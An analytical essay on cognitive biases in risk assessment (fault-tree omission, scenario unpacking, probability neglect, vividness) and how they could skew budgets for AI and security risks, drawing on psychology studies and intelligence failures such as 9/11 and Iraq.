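Risk analysts often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. They used a tree for a car that won't start and removed several main branches for some participants. All participants saw a branch called "all other problems" and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused.

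If people understood what was missing from a fault tree for a car that won't start, they would move its share of the probability to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports what students and professional mechanics did when the tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief (such as vandalism).

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
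|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | Not shown | 38% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |

"All other problems" should have risen to 47% for the students and 44% for the mechanics, but most of the missing share went to the causes still shown. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, 16 of them with the pruned tree, so the difference could be due to chance. The mechanics still gave "all other problems" half of what it should have had, despite averaging about 15 years' experience with cars, and nobody has comparable experience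 of advanced AI causing disasters.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. A short list of AI risks could therefore reduce the total budget as well as skew how it is divided.

Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a cause to be more important when a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the tree as a whole made little difference. A funder that lists attacks on water, power and hospitals separately, but puts every slow social harm on a single line, may give the attacks more money just because they take up more lines.

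Unlike participants in the car experiment, officials who compile national risk registers usually rate each entry separately. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a high rating for one risk doesn't automatically lower another. A budget does have a fixed total, like the 100 failures in the experiment, so leaving risks off a register is likely to do the most damage when officials use it to allocate spending.

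Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible explanations for the result. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). The labels may be ambiguous, so people count a missing cause under a remaining branch. Or people may trust the tree and assume it leaves out only unimportant things. The third explanation would be particularly worrying for an official register, because people have good reason to trust the experts who write it. It would also be the easiest to deal with, since the experts could say what they had left out. If the problem is availability, a general warning that the list is incomplete won't bring the missing causes to mind.

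### Does a big category make its members seem likelier?

Risk registers group risks under headings, and the number of risks under a heading might affect how likely each one seems. In 2014, Isaac and Brough reported such a "category size bias". They asked people to imagine a 26-sided die with a different letter on each side. On average, people estimated the chance of rolling "the vowel A" at 11.2% and "the consonant T" at 32.2%, though both are 3.8%. If the bias were real, a risk would seem more likely under a heading with many entries, such as "cyber", than under a heading with few.

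Perfecto, Nelson and Moore (2018), in *The category size bias*, repeated the work in eleven studies with 10,090 participants and concluded that the bias arose mostly because people misunderstood the question. The average estimate was 14.3% for rolling a T and 7% for rolling an A. Most people's answers were about right, but most of the others clustered near 80% for T or 20% for A. These are roughly the chances of rolling any consonant or any vowel, which is apparently what those people had estimated. When the researchers asked about the whole category first and the letter second, the averages fell to 7.6% for T and 5.5% for A, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

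Isaac and Brough had anticipated this objection. In another experiment, people sorted nine computer security habits into a group of seven and a group of two, then said how likely they were to follow each habit. They gave higher ratings to the habits in the larger group. However, they had formed the groups by picking seven habits and leaving two, so they may have picked the ones they cared about. When Perfecto and colleagues had some people pick two and leave seven, the habits in the smaller group got higher ratings. When people placed all nine habits themselves, group size made no clear difference. Perfecto and colleagues also could not replicate two further experiments by Isaac and Brough, one with lottery tickets and one with basketball teams.

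A small effect remained in one large study even after the clearer wording, so the bias may not be exactly zero. But the evidence gives register writers little reason to worry that a long heading inflates every risk beneath it. A bigger concern is that an official asked for the likelihood of "cyber: attack on a water company" could easily rate cyberattacks in general. Asking for both likelihoods would help.

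### When several scenarios make judgment worse

An obvious way to counter the influence of one detailed story is to tell several. Scenario consultants ask their business clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story for each, hoping to make the clients less overconfident (Econlib 2006). The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this technique on experts, in exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, while gathering forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

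Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but not in the scenario exercises. After experts described several possible futures in detail, the probabilities they gave those futures added up to more than 100%, and foxes were affected most. CXO Advisory's review of Tetlock's book describes this as the danger of being open-minded.

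Support theory predicts the excess, because each story unpacks one future while the expert is judging it, but it doesn't explain why the effect was larger for foxes. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001, online 2017) found that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have turned out differently. This suggests that a hedgehog can dismiss a story that contradicts their theory, while a fox finds something plausible in each story and raises the estimate each time.

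Considering several scenarios can make people less overconfident. Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), reported that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek, in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), found that people expressed more uncertainty after reading scenarios that led to different outcomes. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but between 20% and 50% of the right answers fell outside those ranges.

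Schoemaker argued that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. Detail makes an unwelcome future seem more likely than it should, which offsets the overconfidence that made people neglect it. On this view, the conjunction fallacy is useful if the two errors are of similar size.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A range for next year's oil price can become wider without breaking any rule of probability. When experts give a separate probability to each of several futures, the figures should total 100%, but they can exceed that if the experts raise one without lowering the others.

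Writing a story about each possible future can make an expert's probabilities more accurate or less. In a made-up example, an expert gives an 80% chance that a country's politics will stay much as they are, 10% that they will improve and 10% that they will get worse. After writing a story about each future, the expert changes these figures to 70%, 40% and 30%. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total from an impossible 140% back to 100% and gives 50%, 29% and 21%. If the true chance of no great change was 60%, the expert's estimate has gone from 20 points too high to 10 points too low. If it was 85%, the error has grown from 5 points to 35.

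Considering several scenarios is therefore most useful to people who are too sure of one future, and can mislead people who already take many futures seriously. Correcting the total probability is simple, but doesn't show whether the new shares are better than the old ones. A fixed budget imposes a similar correction, since planners who are alarmed by everything still have to divide the same sum. They may divide it too evenly, giving improbable futures almost as much as probable ones. They may also ask for a larger budget than the risks justify, because nothing forces their separate risk estimates to add up to a sensible total.

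## How vivid accounts affect concern and willingness to pay

A scenario can affect a budget by causing fear or anger, even when nobody's probability estimate changes. Experiments on vivid accounts (those that are concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture) measure how worried people are, how likely they think the harm is, and how much they would spend to avoid it. A change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in the others.

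*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered judgments of it, and that when they differ, the emotion often drives what people do. But worry doesn't always affect spending. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a study in which people named the highest price they would pay for risky investments. The price they named depended on the probability of a loss, but how much they worried hardly did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people say in polls that they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet surveys also find that the public thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

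### Paying more for less cover

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for flight insurance. People offered more for a policy that covered only terrorism than for one that covered every cause, even though the broader policy includes terrorism and so can't be worth less. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, except that people were stating prices rather than judging probabilities.

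Sunstein's explanation is that the word "terrorism" calls up images of disaster, which keep people from thinking about probability. Another explanation, from support theory, is that naming a cause of death makes a loss seem more likely. Support theory better fits a second result, because the wording involved was not vivid. People also offered more for hospital insurance that covered any disease or accident than for insurance that covered a hospital stay for any reason.

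Both explanations could be right about terrorism, but they call for different remedies. A better estimate would help an official who overestimates the chance of an attack, but would do little for one who isn't thinking about the chance at all.

The insurance choices were hypothetical, although Johnson and colleagues give examples from real insurance markets that suggest people make the same mistakes with their own money. Insurance only compensates for a loss, whereas most spending on AI risk is meant to prevent one.

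### When probability stops mattering

Sunstein calls the problem "probability neglect". When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. This differs from availability, which leads people to misjudge the likelihood rather than hardly consider it. Sunstein concedes that it is often hard to tell which of the two is at work.

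His main evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that might end in a short, painful electric shock, or one that might end in a $20 penalty. The table shows the median amount people would pay to avoid taking part.

| Chance of the bad outcome | $20 penalty | Electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
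| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain penalty as an unlikely one, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid a nearly certain shock as an unlikely one. When the outcome was nearly certain, they would pay less to avoid the shock than the penalty, which suggests they thought the shock was less bad. But when the outcome was unlikely, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as the penalty.

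Sunstein then tested a question closer to public policy, with figures similar to those US regulators had considered for arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a small cancer risk. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Sunstein and Zeckhauser repeated the experiment at Harvard, as reported in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010). The amounts are averages.

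| Students | Description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago | Gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard | Plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard | Gruesome | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

In both places, students who read the gruesome description were less sensitive to probability, as Sunstein had predicted. But the Chicago difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the Harvard groups were tiny; one had only 13 students. It is much clearer that payments did not come close to rising tenfold with the risk, even with the plain description. If a million people each paid the $71 the Chicago students offered, they would spend $71 million to prevent one cancer. At the higher risk, they would spend about $19 million for each cancer prevented.

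The gruesome wording also raised payments more for the less likely risk than for the more likely one, by $62 compared with $47 in Chicago and by $152 compared with $9 at Harvard. If that pattern is real and officials respond the same way, a gripping scenario will inflate spending more for unlikely harms than for likelier ones.

Probability neglect can also make planners divide money too evenly. Across both descriptions, the Chicago students paid about 2.1 times as much to remove ten times the risk. At that rate, a risk five times as probable as another would seem only about 1.7 times as important. Suppose planners in the two-risk budget model respond this way to two equally bad harms, one five times as probable as the other. The best split of the 10 units is about 9 to 1, but the planners choose 6.3 to 3.7, which leaves 15% more loss.

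Much of this insensitivity has little to do with emotion. In one study that Sunstein cites, people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Few people have any sense of how those figures differ. Even when people in another study considered several risks at once, they would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000.

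People often sort risks into safe and unsafe instead of weighing small probabilities. Below some threshold they will pay almost nothing for insurance, and above it they will pay far more than the expected loss. Ignoring a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying can be sensible for one person, who has more important things to attend to, but a government with 200 million citizens should expect 400 deaths from the same risk. If officials also think in thresholds, the main effect of a scenario may be to move a risk from "safe" to "unsafe", and a diffuse risk that stays in the "safe" category would get no funding. Like leaving a risk off a list, that would do more damage than a modest exaggeration, because the risk would be ignored entirely.

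People will also pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount, so a cut from 1% to zero is more attractive than a cut from 4% to 3%. This could favour spending on event risks, because a department can promise to close one route into a water company's control systems, while nobody can promise to eliminate the gradual loss of human influence over institutions.

Anger can have as much influence as fear. Sandman and colleagues compared nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements. When the risk was identical, people felt much more threatened by the waste and were more inclined to act. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold increase in risk, and still matched a 2,000-fold increase after the researchers compared the risk with normal levels. Many diffuse AI risks, like radon, have no culprit, whereas a cyberattack has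 an attacker to be angry with.

### Doubts about probability neglect

In another experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee reported that people preferred an emotionally dull prize when they were certain to get it, but an exciting one when they had only a small chance of winning. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this choice with a large sample in *Many Labs 2* and found a slight effect in the opposite direction (−0.08 standard deviations, according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications). The replication didn't cover the electric shock question, so it doesn't contradict that result, but the result is less secure than Sunstein's account suggests.

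Paying more isn't always a mistake. A gruesome cancer is worse than a milder one, so it makes sense to pay more to avoid it, although that can't explain why the tenfold difference in risk should matter less. Some scholars argue that ordinary people have a rationality of their own, because they care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly shared, which a count of deaths leaves out. Sunstein accepts that people care about these things but thinks much of their disagreement with experts comes from neglecting probability.

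He also makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, when it may be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Many AI risks are arguably in that position. But planners who follow this rule must compare how bad the worst cases are, and gradual disempowerment has a very bad one too. The rule doesn't justify prioritizing the worst case that is easiest to picture.

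### How much difference vividness makes

In 1982 the psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid messages are more persuasive and called the effect "weak if existent at all". They later worked on two experiments in which vividness made people rate a message as more persuasive but did not make it change their attitudes more. Communicators tend to assume that vivid messages persuade. If officials assume this too, they may overestimate how much a dramatic scenario will persuade their colleagues.

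*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. On average, vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions by 0.39 more. Without a few outliers, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. An effect of 0.17 means the average person who saw the vivid version was more favourable than about 57% of those who saw the dull one.

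Even the lower figures may be a little too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported no significant effect and didn't give the numbers needed to calculate its size. A test for missing unfavourable results fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes). Four-fifths of the experiments used students as participants, and many of the messages advertised products. The analysis covers attitudes and intentions but not behaviour.

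The effects also varied widely between experiments. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant than when it was unpleasant, so it may have less effect in accounts of disasters. It worked better when people remembered the information. Personal testimony seemed to change intentions more than concrete wording did. Sometimes vividness backfired. Frey and Eagly found that people agreed less with a concrete recorded editorial than with an abstract one, and they thought the vivid details had distracted listeners from the argument.

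Stories have had small effects in health campaigns. Shen, Sheer and Li's *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063 between using a narrative and persuasion. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. A written threat model is at most a printed story, so a simulation or a film may affect officials more than a report does.

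### Single victims and statistics

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one named person than to a large group described only by statistics. In a 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more to a named, hungry girl than to a cause described with figures about millions of people. Maier, Wong and Feldman recently repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found no such difference.

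In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues tested the same idea on AI risks. They wrote short texts about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each had two versions, one about an individual victim and the other about the scale of the problem. They gave one text to each of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

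Concern rose whichever text people read, but it rose slightly more after a victim story, by an extra 0.06 points on the researchers' scale (p = 0.016). Participants rated the victim stories as more vivid, and this difference accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. How much control people felt they had over the risk explained almost none of it. The researchers did not vary vividness separately from the victim, so some other feature of the stories that goes with vividness could explain the gap.

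The study's title gives firmer advice than an effect of this size supports. The difference of 0.06 points is statistically significant, but a funder would probably never notice it. Ward and colleagues didn't measure judged probability or willingness to spend, and they acknowledge that their participants may not resemble the people who make decisions about AI safety. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in the future instead of coming from a news report. For scenario writers, this means a hypothetical event can compete with real ones, at least when it involves a horrible death.

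The advantage of stories may grow over time. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann gave people either a statistic or a story about a product and measured how far it shifted their beliefs, immediately and a day later. The statistic's effect faded by 73% over the day, and the story's by 32%. If the two effects had started out equal, the story's would have been about two and a half times as large by the next day.

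This could matter more than the small immediate differences, because time passes between a briefing and a budget. An official may remember a scenario after forgetting the probability that came with it. But unlike the participants in the experiment, officials can look the probability up again if someone puts it in the budget papers.

### Experiments with AI messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, as many researchers who work on those harms fear. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each read headlines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophic headlines raised fear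 of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another. But in a fixed budget, spending more on one risk leaves less for the others, and the result doesn't show whether the same headlines would change how people divide a sum of money.

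A live event can substantially change people's estimates of a risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience for a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developers met no obstacles, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less.

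The starting figure of 50% shows how unusual the audience was. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of vivid descriptions from the effect of good arguments, or of wanting to agree with a speaker the audience had just enjoyed. Scenario workshops have the same problem when organisers question participants only before and after.

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, then mental health and inequality, and finally existential risk. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives, because that will create public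 demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

They attribute the poor result to existential risk being "diffuse or long-term", but that doesn't fit their own ranking very well. Job losses from AI are a diffuse risk, spread across thousands of employers, and they ranked first. An attack with a weapon of mass destruction is a single event, and it did only moderately well. The popular messages all describe harm that people can imagine happening to them or their families. One of the most story-like messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. So a diffuse risk can interest the public without becoming a dramatic event, though it may need a consequence that people recognise from their own lives.

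This method ranks messages only against one another, so it doesn't measure how much any message alarms people or whether it would lead them to sign anything. Focus groups gave some reason to doubt that concern would lead to action. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, though the result went against the message that much of the AI safety movement had been using.

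Personal relevance alone may not be enough to change support for a policy. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under a different policy. They tested it on two topics, science funding and satellite cybersecurity. The personal stories made the risk feel closer than a standard short story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

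The personal story raised support for satellite cybersecurity much more than support for science funding. It raised support for satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the standard story, and by 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. For science funding, the increases were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 increase could be due to chance.

An attack on a satellite is an event risk, while the harm from too little science funding is diffuse because it consists of discoveries that are never made. That might be why support for science funding barely moved, but people are also more likely to have settled views about it than about satellites. Either way, making a diffuse risk feel close did not by itself make people much more willing to pay for a remedy.

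Many people get their picture of dangerous AI from films before they hear from any researcher. In a 2018 survey experiment by Young and Carpenter, people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding heavy viewers of the films before they answered strengthened the link. The link with viewing is only a correlation, since people who dislike killer robots may watch different films, but the researchers controlled the reminder. It affected people who already remembered the images, much as a reminder of identity theft made cyberattacks seem more likely in the experiment by Bordalo and colleagues.

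### From the public to officials

These AI studies measured concern, perceived probability, the appeal of a message or support for a policy, almost always among the public. None had participants divide a budget between risks. A funder who reads that a scenario "works" should ask which of the measured outcomes it changed.

Experiments on spending outside AI suggest that officials respond to what a programme achieves, but not nearly enough. Toma and Bell asked US government policymakers how much they valued programmes with different impacts. When the impact doubled, the valuation rose by only about a quarter. Two aids, showing two programmes side by side and giving the yearly cost per person affected, increased the rise to a little over 40%, which is still far from double. Vivid writing can't explain the weak response, which appeared even in plain descriptions. People find it hard to judge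 what an impact is worth.

Officials also have their own reasons to respond to a frightening event. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that governments tend to overreact when they can claim credit for acting. Their example is airport security, which has cost a great deal, while tests have repeatedly found that screeners miss weapons. Sunstein accepts that reducing fear is a real benefit, so such measures may still have some value if they calm people. But extra checks can lead travellers to drive instead, which is much more dangerous than flying.

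Public concern can affect budgets even when officials don't share it. Sunstein expects people to demand action against any harm that is frightening enough, even if it is very improbable, and campaigners of all kinds know how to encourage such demands. American law offers some protection against overreaction. Courts have required the workplace safety regulator to show that a risk is "significant" before acting on it, and have struck down a rule whose costs were out of proportion to its benefits. Both tests force an agency to consider probability, which can stop it from doing too much about a vivid risk. But neither test requires anyone to consider risks that are neglected because they are dull.

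## What intelligence agencies learned from failures of imagination

Intelligence agencies have to warn governments about attacks that may have no precedent, and American agencies have got this wrong in opposite ways. Before 11 September 2001, officials had thought of terrorists crashing a hijacked airliner but did little about it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, analysts wrongly told the government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Both failures led to a long effort to remake American methods of analysis, according to *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* (Mattis, 2016). But a method that makes analysts take unlikely threats more seriously can also make them believe in threats that don't exist.

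### A plot that officials had already imagined

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination became the best-known finding, yet the Commission also wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999, intelligence staff at the US aviation regulator listed suicide hijacking among a few ways al Qaeda might hijack a plane. They judged it unlikely because they thought the hijackers would want to negotiate the release of prisoners, which a suicide attack would not allow. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because they thought it was distracting and too unrealistic.

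In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighters but would need the president to say when pilots could shoot, and no mechanism existed for asking him. The exercise exposed this gap but ended without a clear solution, and nobody had the job of closing it. This fits Mengesha and colleagues' view that scenarios achieve little unless a procedure turns them into requirements.

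The 9/11 Commission wanted government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It pointed to a method agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor, in which analysts work out how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and recommend defences. The Commission found no evidence that anyone regularly applied this method to al Qaeda, except when analysing the threat from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

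An analyst who imagined attacking with a hijacked airliner might soon have noticed that the plot needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Al Qaeda had never had such a person, so analysts could have watched for flight training. In July 2001 an FBI report described suspicious flight students in Arizona, and in August the FBI arrested a flight student in Minnesota. The head of the CIA heard about the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The warning level did not change, because nobody had decided beforehand that flight training mattered.

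The Commission knew which plot had happened and acknowledges the danger of hindsight. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threats. Applying the method to every plausible plot would have produced many telltale signs, most of them harmless. Officials also underestimated the scale of the danger. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 2001. A week before the attacks, even Clarke, who was urging colleagues to take the group seriously, asked them to imagine "hundreds" of deaths, not thousands.

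### Treating a small chance as a certainty

After the attacks, some officials went to the other extreme. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes the "one percent doctrine", under which a government must treat a threat as certain if there is a 1% chance that it is real. The phrase comes from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, who attributed the idea to Vice President Dick Cheney. Suskind wrote that Cheney was talking about Pakistani scientists who might be helping al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, recalled a similar remark in his memoir but thought critics had misinterpreted it. He took Cheney to mean that agencies should pursue such a threat as if it were real, not that a 1% chance could justify a war. The two accounts largely agree on what Cheney said but differ on whether he meant it as a general rule.

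It is less certain that the doctrine caused the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes, though Montgomery and Nelson blame it. The analysts who reported that Iraq had weapons were claiming a probability far above 1%, so they didn't need the doctrine to justify alarm. They had misjudged how likely the threat was, which hardly matters under the doctrine.

A 1% chance of losing a city to a nuclear weapon justifies spending a lot of money, but treating it as certain exaggerates the expected loss a hundredfold. Suppose planners in the two-risk budget model face two equally bad threats, one with a 1% chance of happening and the other with a 10% chance. The best plan spends the whole budget on the likelier threat. Planners who apply the doctrine to both threats split the money evenly, which leaves 72% more loss than the best plan. If they apply it only to the less likely threat, perhaps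 because they have just read a scenario about it, they spend the whole budget on that threat and leave more than four times as much loss as the best plan.

### Why one witness can outweigh better evidence

Agencies had a psychological explanation for such errors well before 2001. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He argues in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* that concrete, personal information influences people more than abstract information that may be better evidence. People remember what they have experienced better than what they have read, and words better than numbers, so a first-hand account still affects their thinking after they have forgotten the statistics.

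Intelligence analysts may be especially susceptible to vivid firsthand evidence because they mostly work from other people's reports. A visit to the country they study is memorable and often gives them new ideas, but they meet only a small part of its population. Heuer compares them to a car buyer who hears a stranger complain about a Volvo. The complaint adds one car to the large sample behind a consumer magazine's repair figures, but it may affect the buyer as much as all the others together.

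Heuer cites evidence from doctors, who all knew the statistics linking smoking to cancer. Twenty years after the US Surgeon General publicised the link, radiologists who looked at lung x-rays every day were the least likely to smoke, and doctors were more likely to smoke the further their specialty was from the lungs. Heuer attributes this to vivid experience, though smokers may also have avoided specialties that involved lungs. If he is right, vivid experience made these doctors behave more sensibly, because it supported the same conclusion as the statistics.

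He also describes how analysts can turn a doubtful report into a confident estimate. Suppose a report has a 75% chance of being true and, if it is true, an attack has a 75% chance of happening. Ignoring attacks that might happen even if the report is false, the probability of an attack is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. But analysts tend either to reject a report completely or to accept it completely, and those who accept this one will say 75%. An agency could overestimate a threat this way even if nobody there believed in a one percent doctrine.

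People can also keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In one experiment, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received fake scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were made up, participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. Heuer tentatively suggests that they had thought of reasons for their scores, and that those reasons still seemed convincing. If scenarios have the same effect, reminding officials afterwards that a story was only an illustration may not fully undo its influence.

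Heuer drew all this from other people's research. He did not test analysts, and wrote only that it "seems likely" that they give statistics too little weight. His general claim about vividness is also stronger than the evidence supports, since experiments on vivid messages have found small effects on average. However, meeting a witness might influence people more than reading a colourful paragraph.

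### Surprise attacks and fast launches

Planners may also focus too much on one kind of scenario. Montgomery and Nelson, citing a 1989 article by the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, report that 90% of the 1960 nuclear war scenarios at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Kanwisher thought such an attack was very unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson don't say how many scenarios the percentage covers, or whether they were war games, written studies or something else, so the figure can't show how RAND divided its effort.

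Even if 90% of the scenarios did involve a surprise attack, that share could be reasonable. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* dealt with how the Air Force's director of plans could keep enough bombers and missiles safe from an attack to retaliate. A surprise attack is the hardest test of that ability. Similarly, engineers can test a bridge mostly under extreme loads without thinking such loads are common. The emphasis on surprise attacks is a problem only if someone treats the share of scenarios as a probability, or if preparing for a surprise attack makes another danger worse.

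Kanwisher worried about both. Missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground are useful only if someone launches them in time, so planners who expect a surprise attack have reason to allow only a few minutes for the decision. That leaves less time to check whether a warning is false. Montgomery and Nelson argue that planning for surprise attacks led to nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert and to decision procedures that prioritized speed, both of which make accidental or malicious use more likely.

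Suppose, using made-up numbers, that being ready to launch quickly cuts the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 0.2% to 0.1% by deterring some attacks. Suppose also that a serious false alarm happens every two years on average, and that each has a 1 in 400 chance of ending in a launch. False alarms then add about a 0.125% chance of a mistaken launch each year, slightly more than the risk that deterrence removed. A planner whose scenarios nearly all begin with a real attack will notice the deterrence but may never consider the false alarms.

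However, imagining a surprise attack doesn't force anyone to choose a fast launch. The RAND study emphasised making forces less vulnerable, and a country whose missiles can survive an attack has more time to check a warning. Fear of Soviet missiles could also have led to both the scenarios and the alert posture, without one causing the other.

### Techniques for challenging a judgment

After the mistake about Iraq, American agencies greatly expanded their use of "structured analytic techniques", set procedures for questioning assumptions and considering alternatives. A 2004 law required analysts to use them. Four of them are particularly relevant to unlikely threats.

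In "What If?" analysis, analysts assume that an event has happened and work backwards. They ask what triggered it, what had to happen at each earlier stage, what signs would have been visible, and what the consequences would be. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes one such paper, in which analysts assumed that a harmful event had occurred. They covered possible causes, timing, targets and methods, and deliberately did not estimate likelihood.

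High-impact/low-probability analysis also starts from a specific event, but analysts say that they think it unlikely and explain why it would matter so much. They then describe plausible routes to the event, the signs of each route, and anything that could prevent it. Stating the low probability might keep readers from taking the scenario as a forecast, although Carroll's election experiment suggests that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely anyway.

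A red team plays the enemy, asking what the enemy wants, what resources it has, and which weaknesses it would exploit. This is meant to keep analysts from assuming that opponents think as they do. The aviation staff who dismissed suicide hijackings had assumed that al Qaeda wanted to negotiate, and a red team might have questioned that.

These three techniques suit event risks better than diffuse ones. A red team needs an enemy, and the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't have one. The other two techniques need an outcome that analysts can define. Analysts could work backwards from a country in 2040 whose citizens can no longer change its policies by voting, but they would have to decide when a gradual change counts as having happened.

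Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for explaining evidence. Analysts list the evidence and every explanation they can think of, then mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, because supporting evidence often fits several explanations equally well.

| Evidence | Cyberattack | Equipment fault |
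|---|---|---|
| The software stopped without warning | Consistent | Consistent |
| That night's activity logs are missing | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Items against | 0 | 1 |

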